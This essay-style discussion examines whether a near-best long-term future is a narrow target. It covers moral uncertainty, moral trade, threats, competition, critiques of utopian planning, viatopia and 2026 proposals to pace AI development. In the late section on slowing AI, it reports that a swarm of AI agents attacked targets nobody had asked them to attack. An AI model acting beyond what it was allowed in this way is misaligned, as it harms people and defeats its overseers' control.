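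Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view is easygoing only if it sets a low limit on the difference humanity can make and counts goods and bads together, and that such views are not very plausible. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because every alternative in the table also has consequences that are very hard to accept. A person who finds fanaticism worse than scale tipping could reasonably keep an easygoing view.

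### Averaging over moral views

Most people who think about these questions are unsure which view is right. To illustrate the difficulty, Moorhouse and MacAskill take three views and give each a probability of one third.

| Future | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
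| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia comes to (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533, so it is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the chance at 54%, which is slightly too high. On this average, common-sense utopia is just above the 50% needed to count as mostly great. It would fall below 50% if the view without limits had a probability above 37.5%, instead of 33.3%, and the other two views shared the rest.

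The average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. This is a choice about how to convert one view's units into another's, and the views themselves don't determine it. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this choice matters by comparing two options. The safety-focused option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The upside-focused option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia.

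If eutopia and dystopia have the best and worst values in the table, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option averages −333. The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction entirely because the 10% chance of dystopia contributes −1,000 under the view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

A different conversion assumes that suffering is equally bad on this view and the view without limits, so the worst feasible future is −10,000 on both. On the view without limits, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it becomes +10,000. The safety-focused option now averages about 170 and the upside-focused option about 1,670. This reverses the ranking, although no moral view or probability has changed.

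A third method gives every view the same typical variation in value across possible outcomes. *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that the two options are then almost equal, with safety slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple average for the good reason that it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, this discovery made saving a single star system more than a billion times less important on the unlimited view, although the people living there mattered as much as before. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that unlimited views should generally have more influence than the average gives them, at least when every option is better than extinction, and this makes common-sense utopia look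 worse again.

But they mention a reply in a note. Before learning what the world was like, someone with an unlimited view would want most of her influence in worlds where she could create far more value than is possible in this one, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, she would accept very little influence here. Neither argument seems strong enough to settle how much weight a fussy view should get, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that eutopia is a narrow target.

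### What a small fraction of the best means

A future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be far better than the present, and all its joy and discovery would be real. A score of 10⁻²² makes common-sense utopia sound bleak. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse calls this a possible "missing mood" in his own framework.

A future's score can also change without any change in the lives of the people in it. If physicists proved that nobody could ever leave the Milky Way, the best feasible future would shrink to one galaxy. On a linear view, a perfect galactic civilization would then rise from one 20-billionth of the best feasible value to all of it. The scale measures how much of an opportunity humanity has used, which is useful for deciding what to work on but is a poor guide to whether a future would be good to live in.

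Some people may not be able to give a score. Imagine a woman who prefers common-sense utopia to any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 90%. For chances in between, she thinks that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. For her, the value of common-sense utopia lies somewhere from 0.2 to 0.9, so the question of whether it is mostly great has no answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set such views aside, though they don't consider them unreasonable, and say further work should examine what these views imply for their argument. If many comparisons are like hers, the target has no definite boundary, so neither "narrow" nor "wide" describes it well.

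Cosmos Institute raises a more basic objection, that no theorist can rank possible futures in advance, because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. It cites John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" and the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. Cosmos Institute directs this objection at the saturation view, but it also applies here.

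This is a good reason not to trust any number in these tables very far. But it doesn't make eutopia easy to reach, because the experiments might show that some neglected good matters enormously. Common-sense utopia would be a good place to run them, since it has a hundred billion free people and many cultures. Whether those people could act on what they learned would depend on who owned the other galaxies by then.

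## How likely such a future is

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. A near-best future could also be a narrow target and still be likely, if enough people want to reach it and can work out what it is. Nobody has a record of past civilizations from which to calculate the odds, so every published probability on this subject is a judgement.

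### Reasons for optimism

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects something close to a sublime utopia. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would have merged with far more powerful machines by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. In the last of his six stages of history, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter so that it can think.

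Kurzweil bases this on the computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for about a century, and he argues that each generation of technology speeds up work on the next. Even if this trend continues, it doesn't show what anyone will use the computers for, since hardware that could run a blissful civilization could also run a prison. Kurzweil thinks that evolution moves towards greater beauty, creativity and love as well as greater intelligence, but cheaper computing is not evidence of that.

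In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people often pursue good things because they are good, but rarely pursue bad things because they are bad. Most harm is a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, farmers keep hens in cages to make eggs cheaper, not to make the hens suffer. People are therefore much more likely to try to bring about the best futures than the worst, which makes the best futures more likely. If the best future were a hundred times as likely as the worst, the future would be good in expectation even if the worst were ten times as bad as the best is good.

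This argument is reasonable but has gaps. Some people enjoy cruelty, and a single sadistic ruler with advanced technology could do great harm. Side effects can also be enormous, as the hens show. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* considers the related doubts that future people might be trapped in terrible lives and that humane values might have little influence, but still concludes that preventing extinction is good in expectation.

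None of this makes a near-best future likely. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also thought that humanity, if it survived, would achieve less than 1% of the value it could. The two opinions are compatible, because a future can be much better than extinction and still achieve very little of the possible value. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments in Forethought's essay, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

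### Whether people would agree on what is best

The most direct route to a near-best future is for most people with power to find out what is best and then do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They would have to want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty because she believes that is best doesn't have this motive if she would keep doing it after learning that something else was better.

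A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would probably bring about such a future, given good conditions and time to think. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, because they expect today's broad agreement on the value of health and wealth to weaken once everyone has plenty of both, just as theories of wellbeing diverge outside ordinary cases.

Moral progress is better evidence, since slavery and the subjugation of women have lost most of their defenders. But, as with Franklin, we are judging the past by our own values. The causes of the change may also disappear. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, for instance, they may lose that advantage when machines do all the work. And many groups won their rights by organising and protesting, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed to enjoy servitude could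 do.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. They could also think for the equivalent of millions of years. But their advice would matter only to people willing to take it. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife would probably still buy it if an adviser told him that, after long enough reflection, he would no longer see any reason to put her interests above a stranger's.

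Present behaviour gives little support to the idea that great wealth might make people more generous. The argument for it is that people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, while there are always more people to help. Forethought's essay puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Selfish wishes can also grow without limit, since someone might want a thousand more years of bliss, or more galaxies than a rival has.

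Patient people might come to own most of the world by saving. If altruists' wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, the ratio of altruists' wealth to everyone else's will grow about 120-fold over 500 years. But if people divide up the galaxies thirty years from now, that ratio will have grown by only about a third. Patient savers may also have the wrong goals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality:

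1. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may seem alien to most people, who may then refuse to act on them or avoid learning them.
2. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up in the same place.

The second part is stronger. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Shared human nature is too vague to settle such precise questions. If the best use of a joule is far better than most other uses, each person would regard the other's ideal galaxy as mostly wasted.

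The first part relies on a guess about what the moral facts would be like. People also sometimes act on unwelcome moral beliefs, as British abolitionists did when they gave up sugar because slaves had grown it. But the abolitionists were a minority, so their example supports a weaker hope that some people will find the right view and act on it.

A good future might also come about without anyone aiming at it, just as butchers and bakers made their countries rich while trying to earn a living. If everybody worked out what was good for themselves and pursued it, the result might be close to the best for all. Forethought's essay argues that self-interest gives people no reason to create happy strangers and may even lead them to create miserable servants. The best experiences may also be possible only for minds so different from ours that no human could become one and still be the same person.

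### Dividing the universe by trade

A minority who hold the right view could still get most of what they want by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges "moral trade". For example, Annie may care a lot about recycling and Bob a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer dropping litter, both will think the world has improved.

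Gains are largest when two groups want different things. Suppose the Greens care mainly about nature on Earth. They get 95% of what they want by protecting the whole planet, and the other 5% by keeping distant galaxies untouched. The Expanders want to fill as many of the 20 billion reachable galaxies as possible with happy people, and don't care what happens on Earth. Each group starts with half of the Earth and half of the galaxies.

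| | Greens get | Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% of what they want | 50% |
| Greens take the Milky Way, including Earth, and Expanders take all the other galaxies | 95% | More than 99.99% |

By the 90% standard, both groups now have a eutopia on their own view. Neither has changed its mind about anything.

The Expanders would do less well if they started with less, say 1% of the Earth and 1% of the galaxies. The last 1% of the Earth is worth 0.95 percentage points to the Greens, so they would give up at most 19% of the galaxies for it. The Expanders would then own at most 20% of the galaxies, which is twenty times what they began with but far too little for a mostly-great future. If the Greens didn't care about distant galaxies, the Expanders could get all of them for a tiny piece of the Earth.

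Some obstacles to trade would be smaller after superintelligence. AI systems could negotiate on everyone's behalf with little effort and might be able to make unbreakable contracts. But trade does little for groups that each want as many resources as possible for different uses. A hedonist and an admirer of wisdom can't both have the same galaxy unless they find a "hybrid good", such as minds that are both blissful and wise. If hybrid minds achieve 80% of the best possible outcome on each view, both groups gain by sharing, since splitting the galaxies evenly gives each only 50%. If the best minds on each view are very unusual, a hybrid might achieve only 1%, and both groups would do better with separate galaxies.

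The outcome then depends on how much the right view's supporters own to begin with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as among people in general. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those competing for the distant galaxies. That is encouraging for such a small minority, but on a linear view a tenth of the galaxies provides only a tenth of the value, and not all altruists will hold the right view.

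### Threats, rulers and early decisions

People who can bargain can also threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he hands over his galaxies. Whether or not he gives in, he is worse off than if they had never met. This complicates MacAskill's claim about motives, because Alice would be creating suffering on purpose, though only as a means. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

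Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. Suppose a society uses 95% of its resources well and 5% on carrying out threats, and a given amount of suffering counts for twenty times as much as the same amount of happiness. The future is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, slightly worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't studied threats closely. They add that researchers publish little on the subject because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They conclude that preventing threats could be worth large sacrifices, which seems right on any view that gives suffering extra weight.

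Concentrating power would probably leave the minority out of the bargain. If one person in a thousand would come to hold the right view, a random group of ten rulers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of ten thousand would almost certainly include several. Rulers aren't a random sample, and people who seize power may be less likely than others to care what is best. A democracy could also shut the minority out if the majority saw no point in what the minority valued most and banned it.

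Early lock-in could also prevent trade, since a generation that fixed its values before thinking them through would leave later people nothing to bargain over. But waiting can make a bargain harder to reach. People who lack good health and a comfortable home might give up distant galaxies to get them, but once they have every comfort, the galaxies may be the only things they still want. So the best time to think about values may not be the best time to divide the universe, and an agreement to reserve some galaxies for later decisions might be safer than a complete settlement at either time.

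### Surviving and flourishing

Two things have to go well for humanity to have a near-best future. It has to survive, and it has to use its survival well. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) combines them in a simple formula:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

Survival (*S*) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates the formula with 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Raising survival to 100% would increase that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising flourishing to 100% would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

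The ratio depends heavily on the two judgements. The first three rows of the table use numbers from the series, and the last shows a more pessimistic view of survival.

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
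| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, but that the future would go fairly well if it doesn't, should therefore worry mostly about survival. In the discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill says he isn't assuming the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. The table also shows only how much there is to gain. Making the future flourish may be far harder than preventing a disaster, which MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his view.

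"Surviving" here has the unusual meaning of avoiding anything that essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, even a permanent common-sense utopia falls far below that threshold, so it counts as failing to survive. Any estimate of *S* therefore depends on the moral view used, which should be stated with it.

*S* and *F* may also rise and fall together. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe 2% in the well-run world, compared with 1% and 38% in the badly run one. If people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and they should expect the future to achieve only 1.9% of its potential. Forethought compares this with 10%, the average over the two worlds. But *F* is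 defined as the value given survival, and the well-run world is more likely to survive, so *F* is about 12%. Saving the world is then worth about a sixth of what the formula suggests, instead of a fifth.

The effect depends on those invented numbers, but it's reasonable to think that a civilization that escapes a war by luck isn't likely to divide the galaxies wisely.

A value of 10% for flourishing could mean a 10% chance of a perfect future and a worthless one otherwise, or a guaranteed future that is a tenth as good as the best. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* criticises a common story in which AI either kills everyone or brings something close to utopia, depending on whether researchers solve a single technical problem. The criticism fits well with the arguments about trade and threats, which allow for many outcomes between these extremes.

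### Whether competition selects against goodness

All of this assumes that people's choices will decide what happens. If many groups compete to settle the universe, the winners may be those who expand fastest. In 1998, Hanson described one version of this, which he called "burning the cosmic commons". Colonists use up the resources of each place they reach to get to the next one sooner, so a group that stops to build a happy society falls behind.

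Carlsmith separates two problems in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). In the first, everyone in a race would rather slow down. Two groups that both want galaxies to live in gain nothing by burning them, so they can agree to stop, though the agreement may be hard to keep. The second, worse problem is groups that Carlsmith calls "locusts", which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They have no use for an agreement, because they would rather burn galaxies than have a share of unburned ones.

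Good values could put a group at a disadvantage in other ways too. Its members may refuse to lie or to use suffering workers, they may have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing. Carlsmith is sure that biological humans can't compete with advanced AI as workers, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because work can serve the values of someone other than the worker. A security guard can protect someone else's children, and machines could fight and trade for people who do neither well.

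The main reply to the worry about locusts is that good people can also expand at full speed, and start building happy societies only when there is nowhere left to expand to. The instructions for what to do then would take up very little room in a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years. Digital probes can also check their instructions against spare copies, so their goals needn't mutate as animals' genes do.

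How much this helps depends on how much speed the locusts gain by burning things. If they start ten light years behind and travel one part in a trillion faster, they would need ten trillion light years to catch up, and the affectable universe extends only 16.5 billion. If they travel 1% faster, they would catch up after about a thousand light years. The good civilization would then have to burn galaxies too, at least near the frontier. That would be a terrible waste, but the civilization could still keep whatever it didn't need to burn. Probes that already travel at 99% of light speed also have little speed left to gain.

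The good civilization must also be able to defend what it keeps. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that letting locusts do as they liked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but was more worried about worlds where attackers have the advantage in space. In those worlds, the good civilization might have to spend most of its resources on weapons or stop locusts from arising at all. Preventing them would take something like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, which a tyrant could also use.

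Competition is a serious reason to doubt that the future will be near-best, but it doesn't make a bad future inevitable. It matters most if many groups leave Earth before anyone has agreed on rules.

### The chance of utopia and the chance of doom

Some utilitarians have argued online that the chance of utopia matters far more than the chance of doom. They compare three outcomes. In the first, everyone dies. In the second, a superintelligence follows ordinary human values, and ten billion happy people live around each star in every reachable galaxy. In the third, the superintelligence uses every joule to produce the best experiences, which creates at least 10¹⁵ times as much wellbeing as in the second.

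In this example, utopia has a value of 1, the middling future 10⁻¹⁵ and extinction 0, and their chances are 1%, 49% and 50% respectively. Turning every extinction into a middling future would raise the expected value by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Raising the chance of utopia by one in a billion would increase it by two million times as much. On these assumptions, humanity's survival adds almost no value unless it leads to utopia.

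But preventing extinction also makes utopia more likely. If the odds of utopia relative to the middling future stay the same, making survival certain would double the chance of utopia from 1% to 2%. That is worth ten million times as much as the one-in-a-billion improvement.

Critics also objected to the middling future, arguing that a superintelligence that valued ordinary human lives would surely fit more than ten billion people around a star. If it could support 2×10²³ digital people with 1% of the star's light, and they were equally happy, utopia would be only about fifty times better than this future.

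Other critics pointed out that an AI might have mixed values. If it gave half the universe to the utilitarians, they would get half of what they wanted, and AI companies are more likely to build such a system than a purely utilitarian one. The original argument's defender accepted this and changed his conclusion. A third complaint was that most people wouldn't want to live in the proposed utopia. If every faction worked on giving AI its own values and left preventing extinction to the others, they might all die. The argument also left out futures worse than extinction, which a small mistake in an AI's goals might produce.

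The argument is right that people shouldn't treat all survival as equally good. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* describes similarly high hopes, but with much less confidence that they will be realized. It describes superintelligence with the right goals as our best chance of turning the universe's resources into art, friendship and adventure, but says we shouldn't expect a wonderful future by default if people build AI with anything like current techniques.

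AI researchers disagree about how good AI's effects will be, even in the near term. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and about 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The answers are three years old, and respondents could have taken "extremely good" to mean anything from the cures Amodei describes to a galaxy of blissful posthumans.

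Estimating the probability of a blissful galactic civilization requires multiplying several judgements. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, a 50% chance of spreading through the galaxy if it survives, and a 20% chance of filling the galaxy with blissful lives if it spreads, the overall probability is 8%. Halving each of the last two figures gives 2%, and nothing known today rules out either answer.

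## Whether to aim at a utopia at all

Even a 2% chance of a blissful galactic civilization could be worth pursuing, because so many people might live in it. But people have tried to build ideal societies before, and some of those attempts were among the worst disasters in history. Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin, two philosophers who lived through some of these disasters, concluded that nobody should aim at a perfect society.

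### The case against blueprints

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the Second World War, after leaving Vienna. He compares two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer first works out the ideal society and then rebuilds everything to fit it. A piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil, such as unemployment, tries a limited remedy and checks whether it helped. Popper's case against the utopian engineer goes roughly like this:

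1. Rebuilding a whole society requires a few people to hold great power for a long time.
2. The upheaval hurts many people, so the rulers learn to ignore or silence complaints.
3. Without complaints, they can't tell which measures are failing. If everything changes at once, they can't tell which change caused which result either.
4. Reason alone can't settle what the ideal society is, so the rulers end up using force against people who disagree.
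5. Later rulers may want a different ideal, and then the earlier sacrifices were for nothing.

China's Great Leap Forward followed much of this course. In 1958 the government moved peasants into huge communes, under the slogan that communism was paradise and the communes were the bridge to it. Local officials, afraid to report failure, reported enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 to 45 million.

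Not every utopian project ends in mass death. Americans founded dozens of ideal communities in the nineteenth century, and when the money ran out or the members quarrelled, people went home. Israeli kibbutzim did without most private property for decades, and anyone could leave. Many mass murderers, meanwhile, never promised a paradise. The danger seems to come mainly from combining an ideal with the power to make people live by it.

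In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), Berlin argues that some good things exclude others, so a society that contains all of them is impossible in principle, even under wise and gentle rulers. Complete liberty for the strong leaves little equality for the weak, and perfect justice leaves no room for mercy. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the example that no city could have combined the best of Athens, where citizens had personal freedom and a share in government, with the best of Sparta, which demanded discipline and military service. Berlin also thought that belief in a perfect final society is dangerous in itself, because any sacrifice can seem justified to achieve it.

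### When nobody draws up a plan

Popper's worry about central control applies fully to anyone who would give a superintelligence, or the first space probes, a fixed account of the good life. The Chinese government abandoned the Great Leap Forward after about three years, but a probe could follow its instructions for billions of years with nobody able to object. The worry has little force against a future that emerges from billions of separate choices, and few people today want to plan a galaxy in detail.

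Popper's method also has a limit, because a society can learn only from mistakes it survives. Toby Ord makes this point about extinction in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). So some decisions ahead are too large for either blueprints or trial and error.

Berlin's claim is about values, so it holds whether or not anyone makes a plan. Space would make the conflict less painful, since one galaxy has room for billions of copies of both Athens and Sparta, and moral trade could help people divide the galaxy. But more room wouldn't help a woman who wants to be both a hermit and the mother of six children, or satisfy people who think Sparta shouldn't exist anywhere.

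His warning about the sacrifices a utopia can seem to justify may matter even more for a galaxy than for a country. If the Milky Way could support 10⁴² lives, a total utilitarian should value raising the chance of settling it by one in 10³⁰ as highly as a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive now. A leader could use this calculation to excuse almost any crime without describing the future at all. The best answer is that nobody can detect such a tiny change in the odds, and the crime might as easily lower them. But the leaders most likely to use the argument are also likely to be very sure of their own judgement.

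### Three alternatives to a fixed ideal

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year. He thinks new technologies cause nearly as many problems as they solve, but that the small net benefit adds up. An improvement of 1% a year would make life about 2.7 times as good after a century, if quality of life can be measured that way. People can pursue protopia without agreeing on a destination, and they can undo a small step that turns out badly.

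Small steps can also leave people stuck. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be far lower than a mountain across the valley. Similarly, every small change to common-sense utopia might make its citizens a little worse off, even if a very different society would be far better.

Nozick's answer, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is to let people choose among many societies. He names a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He then imagines that you can create any world you like, but that everyone in it can do the same and leave for a world of their own. If you create a world where everybody serves you, the others will soon leave. A world lasts only if its members can't find a better one that would take them.

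Real people can't create worlds, so in practice voluntary communities have to take the place of worlds. A community may be as strict as a monastery or as communist as a kibbutz, provided that people join it freely and can leave. Nozick calls this process of joining and leaving a filter, since it weeds out bad communities without anyone having to design the best one in advance.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, suggests that this is now the nearest thing to a consensus among people who write about good societies after AI, but also describes how it could fail. Very open borders could let one culture spread everywhere, helped by AI propaganda that targets each person's weaknesses, while closed borders may trap people. A government could even design its citizens never to want to leave. A terrible community could then keep all its members, and the filter would stop working.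 Distance is also a problem, because more than a century would pass at home before someone born 100 light years from the nearest alternative could reach it.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming first for viatopia, a temporary stage in which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to high ground, which lost travellers can sensibly head for before they know where they should end up. He rejects fixed ideals because nearly every past utopia looks dystopian to us now, and he expects ours to look the same to our descendants. He sees more merit in protopianism, which he traces to Popper, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

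| Answer | What people aim at | How they discover mistakes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ideal | One society that someone describes in advance | Badly, if rulers silence critics | The ideal may be wrong |
| Protopianism | The next improvement | They see the results of each small step | Small steps can miss distant improvements and fail in emergencies |
| Nozick's framework | A free choice among communities | People leave the bad ones | Some people can't leave, or can't want to |
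| Viatopia | A society that can find and reach a near-best future | They reflect and debate while keeping their options open | Someone must decide when the society is ready to move on |

These answers can overlap. In a forum comment, charbel raphael suggests combining small experimental communities, a budget for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared aim. The commenter thinks the shared aim would be hardest, because common values usually come from history rather than design.

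### Faster or slower AI

MacAskill models his first group of conditions on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which are things people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for things that would be useful to a whole society, whatever its goals. His second group contains conditions that help a society choose its direction. He calls the list provisional.

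He also asks whether people should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom, as an example of a question protopianism can't settle. He doesn't apply his own conditions to it, but doing so gives roughly this result.

| Condition | If AI develops faster | If it develops more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Comes sooner | Comes later |
| Science and technology | Advance sooner | Advance later |
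| Ability to avoid war and destructive competition | Rivals have less time to reach agreements | Rivals have more time, if they want it |
| Gains from trade | AI negotiators arrive sooner | They arrive later |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Safety research may fall behind | Safety research can catch up, unless a careless rival takes the lead |
| Many possible futures still open | A mistake could close most of them | They stay open for longer |
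| Ability and motivation to reflect on values | AI advisers can help sooner | People can think before they depend on advisers |
| Debate in which better arguments win | AI could help people reason or manipulate them | People have time to prepare for manipulation |
| Decisions that give people what they value | Companies may decide before voters can | Laws have time to catch up |
| Stability | Depends on who wins the race | Depends on whether the slowdown holds |

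A delay would only postpone most of the benefits of speed, while a catastrophe or an early lock-in would be permanent, which favours slowing down. But people who die during the delay would lose their share of the benefits forever, so Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence recommends much shorter waits if only people alive now count.

In 2026, people who build AI began to ask for a slowdown themselves. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Amodei (2026) agreed that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets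 nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He added that the public needs time to deliberate, which is also one of MacAskill's conditions.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

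Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Over six generations, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add up to 12 weeks, far short of Amodei's extra year or two. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the lower end of that range. All of these waits would delay dangerous self-improvement by less if researchers kept making progress with older models in the meantime.

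Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", which gives some support to Amodei's doubts about an agreement.

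MacAskill's conditions can't settle the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, who both want AI to be safe and beneficial but disagree on the factual questions of how long safety research will take and what China would accept. Popper would also have recognized most of Amodei's measures. A two-week wait is small and easy to reverse, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment. A protopian and a viatopian could both support it. They would differ more over how to use the time, because a viatopian would also want people to start deciding who may settle space and what rights digital minds should have, long before either question is urgent.

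### Waiting to decide what is good

MacAskill and Ord promoted one version of viatopia, which they call the long reflection, before MacAskill coined the broader term. Humanity would first make extinction very unlikely, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then settle other galaxies or take other irreversible steps. Hanson collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. By Ord's estimate of how fast the affectable universe shrinks, 10,000 years of reflection would put only about one part in 500,000 of it out of reach.

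Stocker objects that people would have to make many of the major decisions before the reflection began. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, and MacAskill imagines that people might enhance their own minds first. Both are the kind of choice that the reflection is supposed to examine. Hanson adds that ordinary small changes become practically irreversible within decades, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few disasters. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes a related criticism that safety and keeping options open trade off at every stage, so it may make no sense to finish one before starting the other.

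The people who run the waiting period would also have great power, including the power to extend it. Hanson fears that people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal, and that small groups could veto any proposal to end it. If 100 groups must all agree to end the waiting period, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing in any given century, it will last about 3.8 million years on average. But if any one group can break it by launching probes, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so per century, the waiting period has only about a 37% chance of surviving its first hundred years.

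A fixed end date would help with the veto, since the reflection would end unless people voted to continue. But it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving for the stars early. Stocker thinks preventing that would take authoritarian institutions, because the first group to get there could gain so much.

A shorter reflection would avoid some of these problems, and Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could finish it in days. But he points out that people would first have to build the computer safely. He also doubts that philosophers do their best work cut off from the pressures of real life. And if Berlin is right that good things conflict, even perfect reasoning may never produce a single answer.

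Ord imagines a less formal process than his critics do. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he replies to the computer engineer Wei Dai that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have brought great moral progress over thousands of years, and that people should let this messy process continue. He worries that formalizing it could trap humanity. His version needs much less control over what people discuss, but still needs some way to prevent irreversible steps.

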